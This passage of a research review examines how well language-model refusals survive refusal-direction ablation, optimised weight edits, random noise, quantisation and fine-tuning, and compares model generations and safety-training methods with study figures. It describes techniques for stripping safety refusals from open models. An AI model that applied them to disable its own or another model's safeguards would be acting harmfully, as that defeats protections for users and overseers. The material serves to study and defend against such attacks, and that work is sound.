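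| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen pair | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

(The average for the small pair includes a fourth edit, which Young could run only on those two models.)

OLMo fits the claim well, but Mistral Small doesn't fit it at all. In the larger Qwen pair, the optimised edit lost more of its effect. The ranking of the models also depends on the edit. Of the four larger new models, Gemma 4 kept the most refusal after the direction-based edits (66% on average) and the least after the optimised edit (under 1%). Qwen3.8 came third after the direction-based edits and first after the optimised one.

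### Variation between runs

The search for an edit is partly random, so the same procedure can give different results on the same model. Young repeated all ten searches on the two small models with a new random seed. Residual refusal changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. With the optimised edit, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but the difference was 0.0 in the second.

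These repeats give an estimate of the noise. If one result has standard deviation σ, the difference d between two runs has variance 2σ², so with n repeated pairs

σ = √(Σd² / 2n)

which comes to 9.2 points. A comparison between an older and a newer model also involves two results, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of σ√2, or 12.9 points. Young counts a single-edit difference as larger than the noise if it exceeds twice that, 25.9 points. Of the 16 such differences in the four larger pairs, five pass: the OLMo rises under both single-direction edits, the Qwen rises under the difference of means and the optimised edit, and the Gemma fall under the optimised edit.

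Averaging over three edits reduces the noise to σ√(2/3), or about 7.5 points, which gives a margin of roughly ±15 points. The OLMo rise of 36.9 points is well outside this margin, while the average rises in Qwen (10.7) and Gemma (4.7) are within it.

The calculation assumes that σ is the same for large models as for small ones, and the same at every level of refusal. Neither assumption is safe. A model that refuses 4% of prompts can't vary by as much as one that refuses 50%. When Young let the noise shrink near 0% and 100%, the OLMo rise was the only change in residual refusal, averaged over the direction-based edits or measured with the optimised one, that still exceeded the noise. If σ is at the top of its plausible range, even that rise falls within the noise under this version of the calculation. Ten repeats are too few to determine which version is right. Repeating the searches on the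 32-billion-parameter OLMo models would be more useful than any further analysis of the existing runs.

### Starting rates and the choice of prompts

Three of the newer models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors before anyone edited them, and how much a model refuses after an edit partly reflects how much it refused before. The raw figure describes how an edited copy of the model will behave, but correcting it for the starting level gives a better measure of how well the trained refusals resist the edit.

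Correcting for different starting refusal rates by subtracting the difference can mislead. If an old model falls from 50% refusal to 10% and a new one falls from 90% to 10%, they end up level, but the subtraction makes the new model look 40 points easier to edit. This is roughly what happens with Mistral Small, where the correction changes an almost flat result of −1.2 to −19.2.

A better measure is the share of originally refused prompts that the edited model still refuses. In the example, this share would be 20% for the old model and 11% for the new one, if the edited models refused only prompts they had refused before. After the direction-based edits, the share was 43.4 points higher for the newer OLMo than for the older one. It was 13.5 points higher for the newer model in the small Qwen pair, though that difference could be noise. In the other pairs, the two models differed by less than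 7 points.

The choice of test prompts mattered just as much. Four public test sets supplied 772 of the 972 prompts, and the other 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection that Young had compiled. The direction-based results for Gemma and OLMo split like this:

| Pair | Public test sets | Malicious-code requests | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −6.8 | +49.3 | +4.7 |
| OLMo | +45.2 | +4.8 | +36.9 |

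Gemma's small overall rise is the average of a rise in one prompt set and a fall in the other, and a different mix of prompts would have changed its sign. OLMo rises in both sets, though almost all of its overall rise comes from the public one. The small figure for malicious code is hard to interpret because many edited models refused none of those requests and so had no room to differ.

All four test sets are public and appeared between August 2023 and April 2024, before the oldest model in the study. Any developer could therefore have trained on them or on paraphrases of them, and developers of later models had more opportunity to do so. Such training would raise refusal rates on the test questions without making refusal in general harder to remove. The malicious-code collection dates from May 2026, and only Qwen3.8 was released after it.

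### Disagreement between judges

WildGuard's labels are themselves uncertain, and editing a model makes them harder to check. Agreement between two judges is often expressed as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. On the unedited models, WildGuard and a list of 33 stock refusal phrases reached 0.73. On the edited versions of the larger models they reached only 0.40. A second language-model judge, Qwen3Guard, stayed much closer to WildGuard, at 0.90 before editing and 0.82 after it. That is reassuring only up to a point, since two similar judges can make the same mistakes.

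Edited models often answer a harmful request and add a warning towards the end. The phrase list counts the warning as a refusal, but WildGuard usually doesn't, so the list's refusal rate over full replies was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. Applying the list to only the first 100 tokens shrank the average gap to 0.5 points, but errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average. For a typical model, the two rates still differed by 7 points.

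Such gaps are large enough to reverse a comparison between generations. The searches picked the best edit by using the phrase list to count refusals on 100 prompts set aside for that purpose. By that count, the optimised edit left 16 refusals in Gemma 2 and 28 in Gemma 4, so the newer model looked more robust. On the held-out prompts, WildGuard found refusal rates of 26.6% for Gemma 2 and 0.6% for Gemma 4. The two measurements disagreed about which generation was more robust in three of the four larger pairs. The phrase list may not be the only cause, because the prompts also differed.

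The Allen Institute for AI developed both OLMo and WildGuard, and it fine-tuned both OLMo releases partly on prompts from the dataset behind WildGuard. WildGuard might therefore detect OLMo's refusals unusually well. That doesn't explain much of the OLMo rise, which was 36.9 points with WildGuard as the judge and 32.3 with Qwen3Guard.

No person checked the labels. Young recommends that future audits have people label about 100 replies per pair on which the judges disagree, enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within about 6 points. A perfect count of refusals would still not show how harmful the other replies are. Of the replies from the larger edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% as harmful and WildGuard labeled 55.8% as harmful.

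### Normalisation layers and other differences in architecture

An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety training. Editing the weights is equivalent to directional ablation only if each component writes straight into the residual stream. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a normalisation step comes in between. If a component produces the vector u, the stream receives

y = (γ ⊙ u) / rms(u)

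where rms(u) is the typical size of the numbers in u, γ is a list of learned gains, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The edit ensures that r·u = 0. But the stream's share along the refusal direction is

r·y = (γ ⊙ r)·u / rms(u)

and this is zero for every u only if all the gains are equal.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the leak. There, r was (0.6, 0.8), and the activation after ablation was (4, −3), which is orthogonal to r. If a model component outputs this vector and the gains are 2 and 1, the stream receives (8, −3), ignoring the division by rms(u). That vector extends 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units along r, so part of the refusal signal has returned even though nobody trained the model to resist ablation.

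Both generations of Gemma and OLMo have this step, so it distorts the comparison only if the leak grew or shrank between releases. It seems to have grown. Young ran a version of the refined-direction edit that allows for the gains, and it removed more refusal from all four models:

| Model | Further fall in refusal, points | Loss on capability tests, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2 | not marked |
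| Gemma 4 31B | 19.9 | 21.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 7.5 | not marked |

Some of the newer models' apparent robustness therefore came from their architecture. The correction made little difference to the OLMo result, where the rise under this edit shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. The Gemma 4 figure is less trustworthy, because the edit also lowered the model's average test score by about a quarter and may have removed refusals through general damage. Young did not correct the other two direction-based edits, so a leak may still affect their results.

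Gemma 4 also shows that a failed edit can make a model look robust. Removing its difference of means left refusal at 90.1%, slightly above the unedited 89.3%. The search found no version that reduced refusal without shifting the model's first-token probabilities by at least thirty times the permitted amount. However, the optimised edit removed almost all of the model's refusals.

Researchers who saw a similar failure in Gemma 3 attributed it to a few activation coordinates with very large values, which can dominate the difference of means and make it point the wrong way. The edit had some effect on Gemma 2, which also has outlying gains, so the gains alone can't explain the failure. Young did not measure the activations. Without this failed edit, Gemma's average change under the direction-based edits is −1.1 points instead of +4.7.

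Unlike their predecessors, the newer Qwen models also have many linear attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens in a running state. Young suggests that this state could hold refusal information that a direction in the residual stream misses. But such a state doesn't reliably protect refusals, since removing a Llama model's refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba, which depends entirely on one, disabled many of its refusals.

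### Model size

The models within the pairs also differ in size, and in the small Qwen pair the newer model is the smaller one. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tested a much wider range of models in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They applied the same kind of direction-based edit to 24 open models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, and recorded each model's largest drop in refusal.

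The drop did not follow model size. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, lost 22.8 points, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion, lost none. Two similar models from the same family, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, were at opposite ends of the range, losing 38.9 and 1.4 points. This suggests that size does not have a strong effect of its own.

Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that the method of safety training and the architecture best predict the drop. There is reason to doubt the conclusion about training method, because differences between methods almost coincide with differences between companies, which also differ in data, architecture and much else. All six models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, are Qwen3 models. All the models trained with a combination of reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization come from Meta, and both models with undisclosed methods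 come from Mistral. Only one category includes more than one developer. The paper's summary is also not fully consistent, since it gives the GRPO models drops of 5 to 8 points even though they include Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

The evidence on architecture is also thin. Nine of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the paper describes these as more resistant on average. But four of the nine fall into the most susceptible group, compared with eight of the 15 ordinary models, and that difference means little with so few models.

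Hadetskyi and colleagues group models by how they respond to one particular edit. Their resistant group includes a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, whose refusals fell by less than one point. When Young tested a closely related release, Mistral Small 3.2, direction-based edits reduced its refusals from 73.6% to between 4.0% and 28.5%. Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit was narrower because they calculated their direction from prompts about a single subject, and their measurement was rougher because they counted refusals with a phrase list. They acknowledge that other methods can remove refusal from the models they call resistant.

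For a direct comparison of sizes within one family, there are figures from Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They edited ordinary Llama models of three sizes, with no added defence, and measured attack success on the BeaverTails benchmark:

| Llama model | No edit | After the edit | Attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15% | 68% | 48 |
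| 3 billion | 16% | 59% | 84 |
| 8 billion | 13% | 85% | 96 |

The largest model did worst, but it also faced twice as many attempts as the smallest. Kuo and colleagues tried many variants of the edit and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 38% for 48 attempts and 62% for 96, even if the models don't differ. Real attempts are far from independent, so the actual effect of extra attempts is probably smaller. This effect can't explain why the 3-billion-parameter model did better than the 1-billion-parameter one, which faced fewer attempts.

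Figures for an equal number of attempts exist only for versions with added defences against harmful fine-tuning. With one of these defences and 20 random attempts, the success rate was 28%, 19% and 39% from the smallest model to the largest. The 8-billion model was also the most vulnerable with the other defence. This is some evidence that the largest Llama is easier to edit, though the defences may have worked better at some sizes than others. The models also differ in more than size, because the 8-billion model belongs to the Llama 3.1 release and the two smaller ones to Llama 3.2.

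Differences between families can be as large as those between sizes. Among models of one to two billion parameters, Kuo and colleagues report attack success rates after the edit of 68% for Llama, 70% for Qwen and 93% for Gemma, although Gemma was the safest of the three before it. Changing the judge and the selection of test prompts raised the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 85% to 99%, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst sizes.

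*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which tested undisturbed models, also infers that size matters less than developers' safety objectives in post-training. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, refusal behaviour varied less within a family than between families. For example, over-refusal rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With so few generations per family, the differences between families were not statistically significant, and Young's pairs show that refusal rates before editing can rise by 18 points from one release to the next on other prompts. A stable refusal rate is also little evidence of robustness, since the two OLMo releases refused almost equally often before Young edited them but not afterwards.

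### What can be attributed to training

Developers rarely change only one thing between releases. The models in each of Young's pairs could differ in size, architecture, pretraining data and post-training recipe, so the difference in their results measures the combined effect of these changes. A flat result is as ambiguous as a rise. For example, the newer Mistral Small could have better safety training but an architecture that is easier to edit, and the two effects could cancel out.

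With 972 prompts, the refusal rate of one edited model is known to within about three points, but the comparison between model generations includes only four larger pairs. Pooled over those four, the average change under the direction-based edits was +12.8 points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5 that more prompts would hardly narrow.

Four pairs are still enough to refute a general rule. The newer Mistral Small was no harder to edit than the older one, and Gemma 4 resisted one edit but not another. Young also switched off written reasoning in the two newer Qwen models. Their results may not carry over to ordinary use, because refusal in reasoning models depends partly on the reasoning text. Results also conflict within the Qwen3 family. Young cites Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen3 resisted ablation, but Qwen3 8B was among the most easily edited of the 24 models.

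OLMo offers the best chance of tracing a difference to its cause, because its developer publishes the training data. The two releases start from nearly the same refusal rate, and the rise in robustness remains under a different judge and after correcting for normalisation. Both fine-tuning sets contain about 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset released with WildGuard, so adding that dataset can't alone explain the newer model's robustness. But the same prompts can be paired with different refusals, and Young names the wording of the refusals as a possible cause. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Labunets found that more varied opening words spread refusal-related activation changes over more directions and made removing a single direction less effective.

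The results are compatible with this explanation, because they are what one would expect if refusal used more directions in OLMo 3.1 than in OLMo 2. In OLMo 2, the refined single direction was the most effective of the direction-based edits, leaving 3.6% refusal, against 27.3% for several directions. In OLMo 3.1, using several directions was more effective, leaving 41.7% refusal against 65.0% for the refined direction. The optimised edit, which doesn't depend on finding a direction, worked about equally well on both models. But each figure comes from a single run, and Young didn't measure the variety of the refusals or the number of directions in either model.

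Another possible explanation is that the search found a weak edit for OLMo 3.1. To gauge how much an edit changes ordinary behaviour, Young measured how far it lowers the log-probability of the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The refined-direction edit lowered this by an average of 0.088 per token in OLMo 2 and only 0.008 in OLMo 3.1. On the first token alone, however, it changed OLMo 3.1 more. The small effect on whole answers could mean that the edit missed what matters for refusal, or that it removed a direction OLMo 3.1 no longer relies on.

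An edited copy of OLMo 3.1 that someone else had already published refused only 0.7% of the same prompts, and its average score on capability tests was within a point of the original's. At most, then, the newer training made refusal harder to remove with certain edits and a limited search.

The two OLMo releases also differ in architecture. OLMo 3.1 restricts attention to a window of recent tokens in three of every four layers. A change in post-training could explain the jump, but the comparison can't separate it from differences like this one. To separate them, someone would have to fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, each on the refusals from one release, keep everything else the same, and apply the same edits to both.

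## Random noise in weights and activations

The edits that Young and others used on released models targeted refusal, but a model's weights can also change in ways that target no particular behavior. For example, people often compress models to fit on phones and laptops, which slightly changes almost every weight. Some training methods also add noise deliberately, in the hope that the model will behave better when disturbed.

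### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved a chat model's weights θ step by step along a random direction d:

θ(α) = θ + α·d

They scaled each layer's part of d to have the same norm as that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 changes every layer's weights by a tenth of their norm. At each step from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted refusals by checking its responses against a list of phrases.

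Attack success did not climb steadily. It stayed close to its starting level for some distance in both directions and then rose almost vertically. The team called the flat region a safety basin and found one in all four models it tested. To compare the models, it defined a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] over −0.5 ≤ α ≤ 0.5, where S(α) < 100

Here S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, and each reported score is a mean over three random directions.

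| Model | Attack success without noise | VISAGE | VISAGE without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.2% | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 | 73.6 |

(Llama 3 had no default system prompt, so the team gave it Llama 2's.)

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the spread is still informative. Before any noise was added, the four models were within 2.3 points of each other, while their VISAGE scores are 13 points apart, so noise exposes differences that an ordinary refusal test misses. Training doesn't explain all of these differences, because the system prompt also affects the scores. Without one, Mistral falls below Vicuna, and an earlier Mistral release drops from 74.1 to 20.8. The paper also gives Vicuna 73.3 in one place and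 77.4 in another, a gap nearly as large as the one between Vicuna and Mistral.

VISAGE measures a basin's depth more than its width. The condition S(α) < 100 excludes points where every request succeeds, so a model whose attack success jumped straight from 0 to 100 would score 100 however narrow its basin was. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for later work.

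Near the ends of the range, Llama 2 produced only fragments of text, which a phrase list counts as successful attacks. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, gave the same basin shape, so the basin is not an artefact of the list. For smaller changes to the weights, the damage depended on the direction of the change. At α = −0.25, Llama 2 solved a simple sum and complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the request but could no longer make sense of the sum.

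### Basins for other abilities

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added noise to Qwen2.5 7B and found flat regions for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety. They disagree with Peng and colleagues, who thought the basin was unique to safety because scores on three subjects from the MMLU benchmark changed more gradually. Qwen's safety score stayed perfect until the noise in each weight reached a standard deviation of 0.001, while its mathematics and general-knowledge scores held until 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. On this evidence, much of a safety basin may be the model's general tolerance of noise. In a model from the Mistral family, however, the safety basin was clearly smaller than the general one.

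The flat regions are partly due to how the tests are scored. If a test marks each answer as right or wrong, noise doesn't affect the score until it changes how an answer is marked. When Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood of answers instead, the landscape was smooth.

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5 0.5B barely had one, and the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. Size therefore seems to help against random noise, although it did not consistently protect against targeted edits in the comparisons of released models.

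### Why a wide basin doesn't protect against ablation

A model can tolerate large random changes and still lose its refusals to a small targeted one. The reason is mostly geometric. Take the unit refusal direction r and a random vector u of length one in n dimensions. The squares of u's n coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so the average value of (r·u)² is 1/n. The typical overlap between the two vectors is therefore

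1/√n

which is 1/64 for n = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B. (This is the root mean square. The average absolute overlap, √(2/πn), is about 1/80.)

Suppose, as in the two-dimensional example in the first section, that the harmful mean lies 5 units from the harmless mean along r. A random vector of length 5 would typically shift an activation along r by about 3.5 units in two dimensions, but by only 0.08 in 4,096 dimensions. Ablation removes all 5 units. Random noise would have to be 64 times as long to typically cause a shift of that size, and noise that large would overwhelm everything else in the activation.

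The same argument applies to weights. Suppose a matrix that writes to the stream does so equally in all 4,096 directions. The part that writes along r then has 1/64 of the matrix's length. Deleting it moves the weights by about 0.016 on the scale of α, which Peng and colleagues sampled in steps of 0.05. The edit that disables refusal is thus closer to the original weights than the first noisy model they tested. Random noise at α = 0.05 moves the weights three times as far, but it changes what the matrix writes along r by only about 5%, while the edit removes it entirely. These figures are rough because real matrices don't write equally in all directions.

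When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead of picking one at random, the basin disappeared, and safety and the other abilities collapsed at the smallest distance tested. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2's basin is wide along the line from the pretrained model to the chat model and narrow along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. They treat all movement perpendicular to that line as suspect. But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.008 in their measurements, and models tolerate those well. The damage must therefore come from a few particular perpendicular directions.

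The 1/64 figure covers only direct overlap. Noise added at one layer passes through all the later ones, which can amplify or transform it. In RWKV-6, for example, removing even a random direction disabled many refusals.

Steering vectors made for other purposes can overlap with refusal far more than a random vector would. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, such as those for making a model follow a data format, weakened refusal and made jailbreaks substantially more successful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such effects to interference with refusal. Removing the refusal component reduced the disturbance but didn't fully restore safety, so overlap is only part of the explanation. The effects also grew with model size, the opposite of the trend for random weight noise. Because these vectors were all made for a purpose,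 the results don't show what a random vector of the same length would do, and there is still little evidence on random steering.

### Noise in one model, measured three ways

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) that noise in intermediate activations can weaken safety guardrails. It compares this kind of noise with weight noise and quantisation on Llama 3 8B. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only one of sixteen values.

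The table gives attack success as measured by the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and a list of refusal phrases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | Phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
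| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, weakest | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, strongest | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, weakest | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, strongest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every disturbance increased harmful answers, but strong noise also damaged the model's general performance. Under the strongest activation noise, benchmark accuracy fell by 16 points, and the judges' results no longer agreed. From the second-strongest level to the strongest, the rate of harmful answers rose from 37.3% to 62.7% according to Llama Guard but fell from 25.7% to 23.3% according to HarmBench. This may be because the replies were still unsafe in content but too garbled to count as doing what the request asked.

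Quantising the weights to 4 bits hurt perplexity less than the weakest weight noise did, yet it raised attack success by more than twice as much on all three measures. General damage to the model therefore doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps rounding errors have some structure that random noise lacks.

### Rounding errors compared with random errors

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this directly on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. If W is a weight matrix and Q(W) its rounded version, the rounding error is

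E = Q(W) − W

Kaya built models with weights W + aE, where W is the original weights and E is the error from 4-bit quantization. Setting a = 1 gives the real 4-bit model, and a = −1 reverses the sign of every error. In other versions, Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same size.

There were two tests. In one, the model had to continue a reply that had already begun to comply. In the other, it received jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. Two models shifted, each in only one of the tests and in opposite directions:

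| Change in harmful compliance, points | Qwen2.5 3B, reply already begun | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 8-bit model | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The random versions had an average effect close to zero, and reversing the errors reversed the estimated effect, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. The effect also grew almost in proportion to a. This is good evidence that the particular pattern of errors matters, as well as their size. Half the real error barely changed Llama's ability to predict text but lowered its compliance by 5.8 points, so a routine quality check would probably miss the change.

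Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. For Qwen, human labels gave a shift of 19.4 points, larger than the judge's, with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

The random versions varied widely around their average. On Llama, individual versions changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Researchers who add noise only once to each of two differently trained models could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of training. Results on individual prompts are even less stable. In the first test, the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts for the 8-bit models, although their overall rates barely moved.

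Kaya also measured activations along the refusal direction. Rounding moved Qwen's activations away from refusal by 0.80 units, but one Gaussian version moved them by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. Random weight noise can therefore build up a noticeable shift along the refusal direction despite the small direct overlap, but that shift isn't enough to predict the model's behavior.

Results from other quantisation studies vary. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kaya, Kadadekar, 2026) found changes in refusal of up to 57 points with some compression methods, but never more than 3 with one common 4-bit format. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused unethical medical requests. At 16-bit precision, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models, a larger difference than any change due to quantisation.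 The study attributes the differences between models to instruction tuning, but it compared finished models that also differ in other ways. Qwen2.5 7B kept its medical knowledge best under compression, but this did not predict how well it would keep its refusals.

Razan and Shivam (2026), cited by Kaya, report that the refusals that broke under 4-bit rounding were those with the smallest gap between refusing and complying at the first token in the full-precision model. If this is right, training that widens the gap should help keep refusals intact, even if it doesn't address noise directly.

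Pruning, the other common way to compress a model, deletes weights that seem unimportant. Wei and colleagues studied targeted pruning, which provides little evidence about the effects of routine pruning. Liu and colleagues found only that two standard pruning scores were poor at identifying the layers where noise and quantisation weaken safety most. There is still little evidence on how much routine pruning affects refusal, or whether any form of safety training reduces the effect.

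### Safety training and training for flatness

Liu and colleagues went on to train their Llama model on more safety data for 100 steps. They then added a short refinement stage that uses noise itself as the training signal. It draws a random direction v, tries a small step β both ways, and compares the losses f:

g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

The weights then move against g, towards the side with the lower loss. Repeating this step lowers the average loss in a neighbourhood of the weights, which favours flat regions over sharp ones.

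The next table shows how many points each disturbance added to a model's own undisturbed attack success rate, averaged over the three measures. Weight noise is at its strongest level and activation noise at its second strongest.

| Disturbance | Original model | After more safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 9.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 23.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
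| Weight noise | 11.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Activation noise | 20.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 |

More safety training helped a good deal with 4-bit weights and weight noise, but much less with activation noise. It also lowered the attack success rate without any disturbance from 10.8% to 6.6%, so the trained model had a lower absolute attack success rate under every disturbance. The refinement added smaller gains. Extra training time doesn't explain them, because ten refinement steps lowered attack success more than ten further steps of ordinary safety training.

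These gains were specific to refusal. During refinement, benchmark accuracy under the same disturbances changed by about a point at most, in either direction. That fits the method, which minimises the loss on safety data only. Two results are harder to explain. Under the strongest weight noise, the disturbance most like the one used in training, refining all layers brought no improvement, and refining only the most sensitive layers brought a gain of 1.3 points on the HarmBench measure, equal to four requests in 300. The measures of usefulness, perplexity and benchmark accuracy, wouldn't reveal a rise in over-refusal.

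Flatness of this kind is unlikely to stop directional ablation. If the loss is at a minimum, small noise of size ρ raises it on average by about

(ρ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

where curvature measures how sharply the loss bends. In a model with billions of weights, one steep direction adds very little to this sum, so training can make it small and leave that direction steep. None of the disturbances that Liu and colleagues tested targets refusal. Training against worst-case disturbances is a separate approach to this problem.

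Chen and colleagues do have a guarantee that covers every direction. If a model averages a score p under noise of size σ, then after any change of length L in its weights, the average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5 7B on safety, they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score then drops to 50% at a length of about 0.004, and the shortest fine-tuning run they list moved the weights by 0.071. Widening the basin would extend the guarantee in proportion, but it would have to become many times wider before the guarantee covered even that run.

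Training a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 with noise in its weights from the start widened its basin. After later fine-tuning, its loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on was 3.37, compared with 3.49 for a copy trained without the noise. This was a gain in general stability. The experiment measured language modelling and ordinary benchmarks, so it provides no evidence about refusal.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used curvature to repair safety that harmless fine-tuning had damaged. Their method makes harmful text less likely by changing the weights mainly in directions where the loss on ordinary text is flat, so that the model's other skills survive. On Qwen2.5 7B, they compared it with plain fine-tuning and two defences against safety loss:

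| Method | Harmful answers without noise | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 1.5% | 56.1 |

Plain fine-tuning and Vaccine start with many more harmful answers, which lowers their VISAGE scores before any noise is added. The comparison with SaLoRA is more informative, since the two start within two points of each other and end 24 apart. Bach and colleagues give no VISAGE score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so the repaired basin may be narrower or shallower than the original. On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair only partly restored resistance to prefilling. The attack succeeded on 63.0% of requests after the repair, compared with 78.4% after plain fine-tuning and 47.4% with the untouched model.

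## Safety data in pretraining and the stages of post-training

Young could not separate the effect of OLMo's new training from that of its new architecture. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids this problem. Checkpoints are copies of the model taken at different points in its training or trained on different data, and they all have the same size and architecture. If an edit weakens refusals more in one checkpoint than in another, the difference must come from training or chance.

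### The Safety Pretraining recipe

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Pretraining* that refusal training late in development only suppresses what a model has already learned. They therefore changed the pretraining text and trained several versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model design from Hugging Face.

Two classifiers gave each passage of web text a harm score from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score to miss fewer harmful passages. Passages that scored 0 stayed unchanged. A Llama model rewrote passages that scored 1 to 3 as cautionary or educational material. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Passages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. The team also turned these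 dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

For some versions, the team also added harm tags to the training data, inserting a special marker at random in about 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict the marker in harmful text. SafeBeam, a modified way of generating text, uses these predictions to filter several candidate continuations, repeatedly discarding the half most likely to produce the marker next. Anyone who has the weights can generate text without SafeBeam.

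All versions then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included ordinary refusal examples. (Versions with tags also got some tagged examples.) At that point they all complied with almost no harmful requests. They only came apart when the team fine-tuned them on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which have nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on arithmetic |
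|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rephrased text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

With tags and SafeBeam, the rate fell to about 8%. When the team introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, it was about 30%.

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues got a similar result in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), where they started the recipe at different points in pretraining. The model that saw only safe text throughout pretraining was the least safe before instruction tuning. With ordinary text generation, the safest models at that stage had seen only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and the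 full recipe after that.

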